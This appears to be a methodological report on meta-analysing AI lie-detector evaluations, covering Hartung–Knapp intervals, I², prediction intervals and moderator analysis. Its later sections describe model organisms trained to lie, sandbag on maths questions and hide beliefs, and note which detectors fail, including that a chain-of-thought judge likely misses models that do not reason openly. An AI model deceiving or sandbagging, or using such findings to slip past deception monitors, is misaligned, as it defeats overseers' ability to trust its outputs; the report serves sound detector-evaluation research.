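Simulations favour the wider Hartung–Knapp interval. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, simulated 10,000 meta-analyses for each of many scenarios in which the true average effect was zero. A sound method should find a significant effect in 5% of them. At worst, the standard method with DerSimonian–Laird did so in more than 30%, and Hartung–Knapp in about 10%. IntHout and colleagues also reanalysed 689 real meta-analyses from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. Of the 315 that were significant by the standard method,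 79 were no longer significant with Hartung–Knapp.

Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, accept the method as a suitable replacement for the standard one but list several concerns. The main one is that H can fall below 1 when scores agree closely. The interval may then be narrower than the standard one, and occasionally narrower even than the common-effect interval, which rests on the strongest assumption. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, examine an ad hoc correction to prevent this. Shahzad and colleagues apply such a correction by never letting H fall below 1. Jackson and colleagues point out that this floor can make intervals too wide, and suggest also publishing the standard random-effects interval as a check. The judge's scores differ widely, so neither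 the problem nor the correction affects its interval.

### Why the averages disagree

The judge has three averages: a published mean of 0.758, a random-effects mean of 0.85 and a common-effect mean of 0.67 from the calculation of Q. They differ in scale and weights, and the effects of these two differences are easier to see separately. All figures except the published mean are this report's own calculations.

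| Weights | Averaging raw AUROCs | Averaging logits, then converting back |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.758 | 0.849 |
| Common-effect | 0.921 | 0.668 |
| Random-effects (DerSimonian–Laird) | 0.762 | 0.845 |

The first row shows the effect of the logit scale alone. On that scale, a rise from 0.95 to 0.97 counts as much as one from 0.50 to 0.63, so the high Iris scores raise the average by nine points even with equal weights.

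The second row has the largest swing. On the raw scale, AUROCs near 1 have the smallest standard errors, so the common-effect model gives Iris 90% of the weight. Converting the standard errors to logits with the delta method reverses this. The standard error of the 0.970 is about a third of the standard error of the 0.530, but the conversion divides it by 0.029, against 0.249 for the lower score. The 0.970 therefore gets less than a sixth of the weight of the 0.530, and Iris as a whole gets 16% of the total. Snell and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when they tested a heart disease risk score at 25 medical practices, where the practices with AUROCs closest to 1 got less weight on the logit scale.

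All six combinations have the same number of rows, so these weights come from the shape of the AUROC scale rather than the amount of data behind each score. The common-effect average falls from 0.92 to 0.67 when the analyst changes scale, so it is not a stable measure of the judge's performance, and nobody should report it.

Random-effects weights are nearly equal on both scales, so the third row resembles the first. The choice of scale still moves the estimate from 0.76 to 0.85. In the heart-disease example, the two scales gave almost the same pooled AUROC, but the practices differed much less than Iris and Notus do.

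Part of this last gap comes from comparing a median with a mean. When the true logits follow a normal distribution, converting their mean back to an AUROC gives the median true AUROC. The mean true AUROC is lower because the low scores form a long tail. For the judge, the fitted distribution has a median of 0.85 and a mean of 0.79 with DerSimonian–Laird's τ², or 0.76 with REML's. A developer who wants to know the judge's expected AUROC on a randomly chosen benchmark should therefore use the mean. Reports that pool on the logit scale seldom mention this difference. It is small when τ² is small, but for detectors it can be eight or nine points.

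### What the estimate offers

The main advantage of a random-effects estimate is that its interval reflects the number of benchmarks. Treating the six combinations as a fixed suite leaves sampling error as the only source of uncertainty and gives a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.78 around the judge's plain mean. The random-effects interval is 0.49 to 0.97. The narrow interval is correct for the judge's average on Iris and Notus with these three model families, but a developer who reads it as a range for the judge's average performance in general would be far too confident.

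Adding rows to the existing benchmarks would barely narrow the random-effects interval. If each combination had unlimited rows and the scores stayed the same, the interval would still run from 0.50 to 0.97, and only more benchmarks could narrow it further. With 451 studies, Ghimire and colleagues obtained a confidence interval of 0.849 to 0.862, despite wide variation between studies. Unlike a plain mean, the random-effects interval gives evaluators a reason to build another dataset instead of enlarging an existing one.

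The interval also separates consistent detectors from erratic ones. EleutherAI built a detector that used the same kind of access as the baseline judge and scored between 0.859 and 0.976 on the six combinations. Its plain mean is 0.926, and its random-effects mean, calculated as for the judge, is 0.94, with a Hartung–Knapp interval of 0.87 to 0.97. The lower limit of that interval is far above the judge's, which is 0.49. The comparison favors EleutherAI's detector because the team spent a month improving it with feedback from these two datasets, and no interval can correct for that.

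The two intervals overlap, but EleutherAI's detector beat the judge on all six combinations, and a paired comparison would take that into account. The same formulas apply if yᵢ is the difference between two logits, although its variance then depends on how strongly the two detectors' errors are correlated. Shahzad and colleagues compared machine learning with ordinary logistic regression in this way. They assumed a correlation of 0.5, and the result barely changed when they repeated the analysis with 0.25 and 0.75.

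Finally, the method produces an estimate of τ², which a prediction interval requires and a plain mean cannot supply.

### An average that no benchmark produced

The judge's random-effects mean is 0.85, but its closest results to that were 0.949 and 0.611. It detected lies very well on Iris and barely at all on Notus, so a developer who expected 0.85 would have been wrong in both cases.

Defenders of the method can reply that an average can be useful even if it isn't a typical value. No family has 1.8 children, but the figure still helps in planning schools. Similarly, a developer who will use a detector across hundreds of different situations may care about its average performance even if no single situation matches it. The reply is weaker for someone with one deployment in mind, who will get results like those for Iris or those for Notus.

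The logit scale also doesn't make the normal distribution fit, because it corrects skew but leaves the results in two clusters. Depending on the estimate of τ², the fitted model implies that half to two-thirds of benchmarks should have true AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.94, but none of the six results falls in that range.

*Approximate confidence intervals for moment‐based estimators of the between‐study variance* explains that the DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ² does not depend on a normal distribution, and that with enough large studies the interval for the average does not either. Six results are too few to rely on that, so the 0.49–0.97 interval depends on an assumption of normality that the data give some reason to doubt.

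A more serious problem is that the six results come from only two datasets. Each dataset supplied three similar scores, one for each family of subject models, but the formulas assume six independent draws from the population of benchmarks. Shahzad and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing each study at most one estimate per analysis. If each dataset counts once, the judge has two results, an average of 0.961 on Iris and 0.556 on Notus. The random-effects mean is still about 0.85, but with only two results the multiplier from the t distribution rises from 2.57 to 12.7, and the Hartung–Knapp interval runs from 0.00 to 1.00.

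## What I² and the prediction interval each tell a reader

Reports of a random-effects mean usually include I² and a prediction interval. I² estimates the share of the variation between benchmarks that is real rather than sampling error. The prediction interval gives a range for the detector's true score on one new benchmark. Even a very consistent detector can have an I² close to 100%, although readers often take a high I² to mean that a detector is erratic. The prediction interval describes the variation much better, but it becomes very wide when there are few benchmarks.

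### How to calculate I²

I² comes from Cochran's Q. If sampling error alone made k results differ, Q would average k − 1. I² is the excess above that value, as a share of Q:

I² = [Q − (k − 1)] / Q

If the formula gives a negative value, I² is set to zero. For the baseline judge in the lie-detection competition, Q is 318.7 over six results, so I² is (318.7 − 5)/318.7, or 98.4%. I calculated this figure and the others for the competition below, again assuming 200 deceptive and 200 honest replies for each result.

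A second formula makes the meaning of I² clearer. As *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* (2026) explains, Higgins and Thompson, who proposed the measure, wanted to estimate

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where σ² is the sampling variance of a typical study. The judge has a τ² of 1.57 and a typical sampling variance of 0.025, which gives 98.4% again. I² can therefore be high because the true scores vary a lot, or because the benchmarks are large enough to measure them precisely.

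### Larger benchmarks raise I²

Suppose a detector has a median true AUROC of 0.90 and a τ of 0.3 on the logit scale, so its true AUROC is between 0.83 and 0.94 on 95% of benchmarks. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives the sampling variance for any benchmark size, which together with τ determines I² (own calculation).

| Examples per class | τ² | Sampling variance | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.127 | 41% |
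| 500 | 0.09 | 0.013 | 88% |
| 5,000 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 99% |

The detector is equally consistent in every row. Only the size of the benchmarks changes, and I² goes from moderate to almost 100%. With 5,000 examples per class, this detector has about the same I² as the judge, whose τ is four times as large.

Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, showed the same effect with medical data. They took a real meta-analysis and simulated making every trial two, three or more times as large. The estimate of τ² stayed the same on average, while I² rose quickly to nearly 100%. They found a similar pattern in 157 published meta-analyses. They recommend judging variation between trials by whether it matters to patients, which I² does not measure.

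Fixed cut-offs for I² make the problem worse. According to *Reinterpreting I2 Thresholds* (2026), the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide for medical reviewers, labels an I² of 50% or more as "high" heterogeneity. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* finds no theoretical justification for such thresholds. On benchmarks with 5,000 examples per class, I² would reach 50% for a detector with a median AUROC of 0.90 even if its true AUROC stayed between 0.89 and 0.91 on 95% of benchmarks, a variation that few developers would call unreliable.

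Many safety benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of examples, so I² will be near 100% for almost any detector whose scores really differ between benchmarks. In the competition, I² is 91% for EleutherAI's own text-based detector and 98% for the judge, but the judge's τ² is more than three times as large (1.57 against 0.47). The judge's lowest AUROC was 0.526, compared with 0.859 for the other detector.

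I² also gives developers an incentive to use smaller benchmarks. They could lower it by cutting every benchmark to 50 examples per class, which would make the evaluation worse and leave the detector unchanged.

### What I² is good for

Defenders of I² can say that these complaints concern a use it was never meant for. Its users came to treat it as a final judgment, but *Reinterpreting I2 Thresholds* describes it as a tool designed to guide the search for causes of variation, particularly in meta-analyses of ten or more studies.

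I² is meant to help an evaluator decide where to focus effort. If it is low and the benchmarks are large, the differences between scores are small and there is little to explain. If it is high, testing more examples from the same benchmarks won't bring the scores together, and the evaluator should look for moderators, such as the type of lie or the subject model. The judge's I² of 98% is a good reason to ask how Iris differs from Notus.

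A high I² also indicates that errors in the sampling variances will have little effect on τ². The judge's standard errors depend on an assumed split between honest and deceptive replies and on the assumption that replies are independent. If the true sampling variances were four times as large, I² would fall only from 98% to 94% and τ² from 1.57 to 1.50, so these assumptions have little effect on the judge's pooled result.

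Low values need more caution because sampling error can hide real variation. It hid most of the variation for the detector in the table, which had an I² of only 41% on small benchmarks. The number of benchmarks also matters. *Evolution of Heterogeneity (I2) Estimates and Their 95% Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that I² may be particularly unreliable with fewer than about ten trials, and that it can shift when new trials are more or less precise than the earlier ones. Most meta-analyses have fewer than ten studies. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* (2015) cites surveys of the Cochrane Library in which the median number of studies per meta-analysis was seven, six or three.

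An evaluator can reasonably report I² alongside τ² as evidence that sampling error does not explain the differences between benchmarks. I² should not appear alone, because readers cannot tell from it whether a detector's AUROC varies by 0.02 or by 0.40.

### Deriving the prediction interval

A prediction interval puts the variation back on the scale of the scores. The usual formula comes from Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, and Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2019), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, set out its derivation:

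1. The detector's true score on a new benchmark differs from the population average, μ, by an amount with variance τ².
2. The estimated mean also differs from μ, by an error with variance SE², the square of its standard error.
3. The new benchmark played no part in the estimate, so the two differences are independent and their variances add up. The gap between the new true score and the estimated mean has variance τ² + SE².
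4. If τ² were known, 95% of such gaps would be smaller than 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²). Because τ² is only an estimate, a larger value from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom replaces 1.96.

The interval is therefore

μ̂ ± t(k − 2) × √(τ² + SE²)

where μ̂ is the estimated mean. For the judge, μ̂ is 1.70 on the logit scale, τ² is 1.57 and SE² is 0.27. The square root of their sum is 1.36, and the t value for four degrees of freedom is 2.78, so the interval is 1.70 ± 3.77. After conversion, the judge's true AUROC on a new benchmark could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.996.

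The confidence interval for the judge's average was already wide, at 0.49 to 0.97. It would shrink towards a point as evaluators added benchmarks. The prediction interval would narrow too, but only until its width reflected τ alone.

The formula covers the true score on the new benchmark. The measured score will also include sampling error, so forecasting it requires a third variance under the square root. For the judge, this would only move the lower limit from 0.11 to 0.10, even if the new benchmark had just 27 examples per class. It would matter more for a consistent detector, where sampling error makes up a larger share of the total variance.

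### Where the judge's interval gets its width

An interval from 0.11 to 0.996 covers almost the whole scale, but only part of that width comes from variation in the judge's performance. Adding the sources of uncertainty one at a time shows how much each contributes (own calculations).

| Uncertainty included | Half-width (logits) | Range of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between benchmarks, with μ and τ treated as known | 2.46 | 0.32–0.98 |
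| The same, plus uncertainty about μ | 2.66 | 0.28–0.99 |
| The same, plus uncertainty about τ | 3.77 | 0.11–0.996 |

About two-thirds of the prediction interval's half-width comes from differences between benchmarks, and most of the rest comes from estimating τ with only six results. If the organisers tested the judge on hundreds more benchmarks and the estimates of μ and τ stayed the same, the interval would narrow to 0.32–0.98. With the larger REML estimate of τ², the interval from the six results widens to 0.04–0.999.

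The first row still assumes that the true logits follow a normal distribution. The judge's lowest score was 0.526, and nothing in the data suggests that it ranks honest replies above deceptive ones. The range extends down to 0.32 because a normal curve is symmetric, so a range wide enough to cover the high Iris scores also covers values equally far below the mean. An AUROC of 0.11 would be lower than 0.338, the lowest score EleutherAI published for any of the competition's baseline detectors.

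Reversed rankings occur with probes. EleutherAI ran the probes it still had from the competition on a wider collection of datasets, and each fell below chance on at least one. A lower limit below 0.5 is therefore a realistic warning for a probe. For a judge model that reads the conversation and looks for false statements, such a limit is more likely to result from the normal assumption.

The prediction interval is best supported between about 0.53 and 0.97, because the judge has already scored at both of those values. The rest of the interval is a reasonable allowance for how little data there is, but its exact limits are not very reliable.

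The width of a prediction interval depends on the detector as well as on the number of results. EleutherAI's text-based detector also has six results, and its prediction interval is 0.65 to 0.99. That interval should be somewhat wider, because the team tuned the detector on these two datasets, but it still excludes chance performance, unlike the judge's interval.

### An interval from two published numbers

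Papers often publish only a mean and a standard deviation across benchmarks, but a reader can still estimate a rough prediction interval. For example, the baseline probe of Natarajan and colleagues had a mean AUROC of 0.689 on ten benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.165.

The standard error of the mean is 0.165/√10, or 0.052. Multiplying by 2.26, the t value for nine degrees of freedom, gives ±0.12. The probe's average over a population of such benchmarks is then between 0.57 and 0.81.

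For one new benchmark, the variance of the scores and the variance of the mean add up as before, and the square root of their sum is 0.165 × √(1 + 1/10) = 0.173. Multiplying by 2.26 gives ±0.39. The k − 2 rule would give ±0.40. This report's own calculations treat the ten benchmarks as equally precise and include sampling error in the standard deviation, where it makes little difference because the scores are so far apart.

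A developer who knows the average to within 0.12 can therefore predict the next result only to within 0.39. The prediction interval runs from 0.30 to 1.08, but an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Calculating the interval on the logit scale, which has no upper limit, and converting it back to AUROC would keep it below 1.

But converting only the two summary numbers to logits is too crude. The delta method gives an interval of 0.26 to 0.93, which excludes the 0.984 that the probe scored on one benchmark. The method treats the logit curve as nearly straight around the mean, and these scores are too spread out for that approximation to hold. A proper interval needs all ten scores, so authors should publish them individually.

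### How often the intervals are right

If we repeatedly collect a set of benchmarks, calculate a 95% prediction interval and test the classifier on one more benchmark, the interval should contain the classifier's true score on that benchmark 95% of the time. Simulations can check this because their true scores are known.

Nagashima and colleagues found that the usual 95% prediction interval covers far fewer than 95% of new results when there are few studies or when τ² is small. They trace this to treating the estimated mean as normally distributed and the estimated variance as following a chi-squared distribution, two approximations that don't hold well in small samples. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2021) later reported in *pimeta* that the interval was accurate in simulations only when I² was between 42% and 99% and there were more than 25 studies. Hardly any published detector evaluations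 use that many benchmarks.

Other results are more encouraging for detectors. The 2019 paper describes work by Partlett and Riley, who estimated τ² by REML and took SE from the Hartung–Knapp method. Coverage was close to 95% with as few as five studies when τ² was large, as it usually is for detectors. For the judge, this method gives the 0.04–0.999 interval, and the extra width may be necessary for coverage close to 95% with six results.

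All the simulations in the 2019 paper drew the true effects from a normal distribution, so they provide little evidence about scores that fall into two clusters, as the judge's scores do.

Forecasts of real studies are a harder test. In *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used published meta-analyses to predict the results of ManyBabies, a project in which many laboratories repeat well-known experiments on infants. The results already existed, but the first author made the forecasts before seeing them. The standard intervals below allow for the sampling error of each new result.

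| Experiment | Published estimates | New results | Share inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do infants prefer speech addressed to infants? | 51 | 104 | 100% |
| Do infants prefer helpers to hinderers? | 138 | 33 | 84.8% |

The interval contained 100% of the new results only because it was very wide, and the forecast was too high for 89% of them. Li and colleagues attribute much of this kind of error to publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive findings. When they assumed that significant positive results were 4.7 times as likely to be published and reweighted the studies accordingly, the forecast was too high for only 53%.

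In the second experiment, the interval was based on 138 estimates but still missed five of the 33 new results. Correcting for publication bias brought one of those five inside. All the laboratories had followed the same protocol, yet their results varied more than any of the models predicted, probably because of unrecorded factors. More data from the old population did not help much in predicting results from a new population that differed from it.

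Li and colleagues also ran 81 simulated scenarios with 20, 50 or 100 published studies and skewed true effects. In the scenarios with strong publication bias, an interval that did not correct for the bias covered less than 85% of new results on average.

Evaluations of detectors could have similar problems, because developers choose which benchmark results to publish. If they leave out poor results, the prediction interval will be centred too high and will probably be too narrow. Correcting for this requires an assumed selection ratio. Li and colleagues could take one from a database of studies in developmental psychology, but evaluators of detectors have no comparable source.

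### Alternatives to the usual interval

Nagashima and colleagues propose an interval based on thousands of random draws of τ² that are consistent with the observed Q, instead of a single estimate. For each draw, a computer recalculates the weights and the mean, then simulates a new true score, allowing for error in the mean. The middle 95% of the simulated scores form the interval. In their simulations, the interval was accurate with as few as three studies and with I² from 7% to 99%.

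*pimeta*, the software that implements the method, includes an example with ten trials. The average effect is −0.33, with a confidence interval of −0.57 to −0.10 and a simulated prediction interval of −0.88 to 0.22. The usual formula gives a prediction interval of −0.76 to 0.09 (own calculation), so the simulated interval is almost 30% wider. With either method, the treatment works on average, but a new trial might find no benefit. The simulation method still assumes that true effects are normally distributed, so it corrects for a small number of trials but not for true effects that fall into clusters.

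A second alternative drops the normal assumption. Li and colleagues shrink each study's estimate towards the mean, depending on its sampling error, so that the adjusted estimates vary about as much as the true effects should. They then smooth these values into a curve and take its middle 95%. The judge's six scores are too few to show what lies beyond or between its clusters, even though the curve can have two peaks. After adjustment, the scores run from 0.528 to 0.969, almost the same range as before. Even with 100 studies in the simulations, coverage stayed below 95%.

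The simplest alternative is the range from the lowest score to the highest. If all benchmarks are independent draws from one population, the next score after k benchmarks is equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls inside the range with probability (k − 1)/(k + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. This probability is 71% for six benchmarks and 82% for ten, and it reaches 95% only with 39. If the judge's six results were independent, a developer could report their range, 0.526 to 0.970, as a 71% prediction interval. They come from only two datasets, so the true probability is probably lower.

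Developers who require a minimum AUROC may find a probability more useful than an interval. The t distribution used to calculate the prediction interval also gives the probability that the true AUROC on a new benchmark will fall below any chosen level (own calculations).

| Detector | Chance of AUROC below 0.50 | Chance of AUROC below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge | 14% | 41% |
| EleutherAI's text-based detector | 1% | 8% |

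These probabilities still depend on the normal assumption, but they are less sensitive to the extreme tails than the limits of a 95% interval are. They are also likely to be what a developer wants to know. For example, a developer who needs an AUROC of at least 0.80 can see that the judge has roughly a two-in-five chance of falling below it.

### When a result counts as general

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, from November 2026, shows how evaluators of language technology can use these methods. It compares systems that label short texts as joy, sadness, anger or fear, using ten datasets in five languages. Some of the systems had no training for the task, while others were encoders, smaller models trained on one of the emotion datasets.

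The study treats the ten test sets as a sample from a population of datasets. A difference holds "on our datasets" if the mean over the test sets is significant. It is "generalisable to new datasets" if the mean is also significant in a random-effects analysis using REML and the Hartung–Knapp method. Three comparisons involving Jev, one of the untrained systems, illustrate the distinction. Differences are in F1 points, on a scale of 0 to 100.

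| Jev compared with | Test sets | Mean difference | 95% prediction interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First encoder, trained on the target dataset | 10 | −0.9 | −22 to 20 | inconclusive |
| First encoder, trained on other datasets | 10 | +15.5 | −1 to 32 | generalisable |
| Second encoder, trained on other datasets | 8 | +8.3 | −13 to 29 | on these datasets only |

On average, Jev performed about as well as an encoder trained on the target data, but it was 13 points better on one dataset and 18 points worse on another. The prediction interval allows a similar gap in either direction on the next dataset. I² was 97%, which confirms that the differences between datasets are real but doesn't measure their size. τ does, and it was 0.085, so Jev's true lead or deficit typically varies by about nine points between datasets.

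In the third comparison, Jev's eight-point lead was significant on the eight test sets taken together, but the random-effects test gave a p-value of 0.085, so the study does not extend the claim to new datasets. Most papers would report a result like this as a clear win. These tests have little power with only eight or ten datasets, so Jev's lead may well be general, but the data don't establish that it is.

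The study's rule is less strict than the word "generalisable" suggests, because it applies to the average difference over new datasets, not the difference on each one. The second comparison passes although its prediction interval includes zero. If the model is right, the encoder would beat Jev on about 3% of new datasets (own calculation). If the rule required the whole prediction interval to lie above zero, none of the study's eight comparisons between untrained systems and encoders from other datasets would pass.

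The timing of the analysis also weakens the evidence somewhat. The researchers wrote their plan after seeing each system's average score, and added the random-effects analysis after the first results. They disclose both facts and recommend that future comparisons include a prediction interval.

Evaluators can apply either rule to a single detector by replacing zero with the lowest acceptable AUROC. If the requirement is to beat chance, the competition's judge fails both rules and EleutherAI's text-based detector passes both. If the requirement is 0.80, EleutherAI's detector passes only the rule based on the mean, because the confidence interval for its average starts at 0.87 but its prediction interval starts at 0.65. That might be enough for a company that will use the detector in many different settings and can tolerate a few failures, but a company with a single deployment should pay more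 attention to the prediction interval.

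## The case for separate results by type of case

A random-effects model measures how widely a detector's scores vary but doesn't explain why. It treats the judge's near-perfect results on Iris and near-chance results on Notus as draws from one population. When scores vary widely, researchers can also find out which kinds of case the detector handles well and publish a separate figure for each. A developer worried about one kind of lie could then use the figure for that kind alone.

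Natarajan and colleagues argue for this approach to deception probes. Their baseline probe learns from a general instruction to be honest or deceptive, and its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten benchmarks. They wrote 57 alternative pairs of instructions, 16 of which each target one kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies. They then compared three ways of choosing a probe.

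| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on 150 held-out examples | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each benchmark, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

Switching probes between benchmarks gained eleven points, compared with three from a better general probe. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should stop looking for a universal deception detector. They advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them most, build probes for those kinds, and test them on matching scenarios instead of generic benchmarks.

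The 0.797 is an upper bound on what these probes could achieve, because the researchers picked each benchmark's probe after seeing how every probe scored on it. Even if 16 probes were equally good, one would score highest by luck. On MASK known facts, a benchmark of about 200 replies in which models lie about facts under pressure, the highest score among 16 equally good probes would exceed their true AUROC by up to about 0.07 (own calculation, assuming independent errors). The actual gain there was 0.323, far more than luck could explain. On most of the other benchmarks, the gain was between 6% and 13% of the baseline score, and luck could explain much of it.

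Two further experiments suggest how much of the gain a developer could expect in practice. In the first, the researchers split each benchmark in half, chose the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. It came first again 45% of the time, against 6% by chance. In the second, they generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types of deception. The probe written for each type beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 datasets but ranked in the top three on only eight. Knowing the type in advance therefore usually helps, but it often doesn't identify the best probe.

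### Splitting the competition results

In meta-analysis, a moderator is a feature that may explain differences between studies. The simplest moderator analysis sorts the studies into subgroups and pools the results within each. The judge's six results can be split by dataset into two subgroups of three. Cochran's Q then divides into a part within the datasets and a part between them. The figures for the competition here and below are this report's own calculations, based on the same assumption of 200 deceptive and 200 honest replies per result.

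| Source of variation | Q | Average Q if only sampling error were present |
|---|---|---|
| Between families of subject models, on Iris | 2.3 | 2 |
| Between families of subject models, on Notus | 5.6 | 2 |
| Between Iris and Notus | 310.8 | 1 |
| Total | 318.7 | 5 |

The between-group part is the test statistic. With two subgroups, it would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time, so a value of 311 is very strong evidence that the judge performs differently on the two datasets. The two within-group parts add up to 7.9, below the 5% cut-off of 9.5, so the judge may perform equally well on all three model families within each dataset.

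Cochrane prefers a version of this test that allows true scores to vary within subgroups, because the simpler version produces too many false positives. The preferred version requires an estimate of τ² for each subgroup, and three results are too few to estimate it well. *Motivational power of future time perspective*, a meta-analysis in psychology, handles small subgroups by using one τ² estimate for all of them. With a shared estimate of 0.02, the judge's between-group Q falls from 311 to 204, which is still far larger than chance would explain.

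Subgroup results can be much more precise than an overall average. The judge's mean AUROC is 0.96 on Iris, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.94 to 0.98, and 0.56 on Notus, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.63. The interval for the overall average is 0.49 to 0.97.

Cochrane also warns against judging a moderator by whether each subgroup is significant on its own. The judge's score is significantly better than chance on Iris but not on Notus. That alone would be weak evidence of a difference between them, because a subgroup can miss significance just by having too little data. The evidence for a difference comes from comparing the two subgroups directly.

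### A label is not an explanation

Meta-regression does the same job with an equation, and also works for moderators that are numbers:

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

As before, yᵢ is the score and eᵢ is sampling error. The moderator's value is xᵢ, and β₁ is the change in the average true score when the moderator rises by one unit. The random effect uᵢ now covers only the differences the moderator doesn't explain. If x is 0 for Iris and 1 for Notus, β₀ is the judge's average logit on Iris (3.19) and β₁ is −2.97.

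The share of between-benchmark variance that a moderator explains is

R² = (τ² without the moderator − τ² with it) / τ² without the moderator

Accounting for the dataset reduces the judge's τ² from 1.57 to 0.02, so the dataset explains 99% of the variance. Many medical meta-analyses use this measure of explained variance, including *Estimate of adolescent alcohol use in China*.

Despite that 99%, a developer with a new dataset cannot use the regression, because it only predicts scores on Iris and Notus. If the organisers added a fourth family of subject models, the regression would predict an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.98 on Iris and between 0.41 and 0.69 on Notus. The moderator records which dataset each score came from, but not the property of Notus that makes its lies hard to detect. The developer needs to know that property to decide whether new cases will resemble Notus or Iris.

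With only two datasets, every property that differs between them explains the gap equally well. Notus might have subtler lies, longer conversations, rarer facts or more label errors, and R² would be 99% for each. EleutherAI's researchers could not inspect the datasets to find the cause, because the organisers kept the contents of both secret.

They tested one plausible property experimentally, which was whether the judge knows the facts that the subject model is lying about. They found 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired all 120 with the same reply, in which the model says it doesn't know the answer. The reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest. Three judge models reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, although the replies were identical. Whether a judge model could answer the question itself was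 a better predictor of the label, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions where the judge's knowledge was the same, its ability to separate lies from honest replies was indistinguishable from chance.

This is much stronger evidence for a moderator than the comparison of Iris with Notus, because the researchers held the reply constant. It also gives developers something to check in advance. A judge of this kind should do worse on lies about private matters, such as a model's own goals, than on lies about geography. Whether this explains the judge's failure on Notus is still unknown.

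### Prompted and trained lies

The most discussed moderator for lie detectors is whether the subject model lies because it was prompted to or because it was trained to. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on both kinds of lie. The Apollo probe is built much like the baseline of Natarajan and colleagues. The unrelated-questions classifier looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the subject model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to its reply. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations as it answers a question about whether it lied. The fourth is a judge model that reads the chain of thought.

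The prompted lies came from trivia questions paired with instructions that gave the subject models various reasons to lie. The trained lies came from 13 model organisms built with seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, deliberately failing English-language maths questions, or assuming the user's gender while denying any knowledge of it. The table gives balanced accuracy, where chance is 0.5.

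| Detector | Prompted lies, varied | Prompted lies about the user's gender | Trained lies, all organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95–0.97 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.82 |

In the first and last columns, the trained models' lies are harder to detect than the prompted models' lies, which could be due to the training or to the content of the lies. The prompted models gave wrong answers to trivia questions, while the trained ones denied things about themselves. Cooney and colleagues therefore ran a third test, in which they prompted an untrained model to behave like the gender organisms.

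The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier scored no better on this prompted version than on the trained organisms, so their failure probably has more to do with the kind of lie than with training. The Did-You-Lie probe kept its accuracy on the prompted version, so training is the more likely cause of its drop. Someone who ran a subgroup analysis on only the first and last columns would have concluded that training was the moderator for all three detectors, which is probably wrong for the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier.

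The third test covers only one subject model and two of the seven behaviours, both about gender, so it doesn't answer the question for the other five. All 13 organisms come from a single training recipe applied to two closely related models, and a model that learned to lie another way might be easier or harder to detect. Some of the Apollo probe's drop comes from its threshold, since its AUROC on trained lies was still 0.75.

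The judge would probably score below 0.82 on a model that lied without writing down its reasons. To make sure that the organisms really held their hidden beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded training examples in which the belief did not show in the chain of thought. The organisms therefore tend to reason openly about what they are hiding, which is ideal for a judge that reads their reasoning. A full label for this subgroup would be "trained lies that the model admits to in its reasoning", because a developer who reads only "trained lies" would expect too much of the judge.

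### The capability of the subject model

The subject model's capability may matter too, since all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues publish the scores for all 31 models, so readers can estimate how much capability explains. The example below uses the Apollo probe on prompted lies, and measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which these models score between 9 and 54. The regression gives each model equal weight, because all of them faced the same kind of test with about the same number of samples (own calculation):

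balanced accuracy = 0.753 + 0.0028 × index

A model ten points higher on the capability index has a balanced accuracy about three percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 4.5 points. This relationship is clearly significant, but a significant moderator can still be of little help in predicting the next result. The index explains only 26% of the variance between subject models, and for a new subject model of average capability, knowing its index narrows the 95% prediction interval only from ±0.15 to ±0.13.

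Capability is also confounded with other features of the models. The five Qwen 3 models have capability indices of 13 to 16, and the Apollo probe scored between 0.64 and 0.87 on them. On the six newer Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models, with indices of 27 to 46, it scored between 0.84 and 0.95. Within the newer group, the probe's score shows no sign of improving with capability. It was 0.89 on the weakest model and 0.84 on the strongest. Eleven models are too few to rule out an effect of capability, but something else that changed between generations could explain the pattern equally well.

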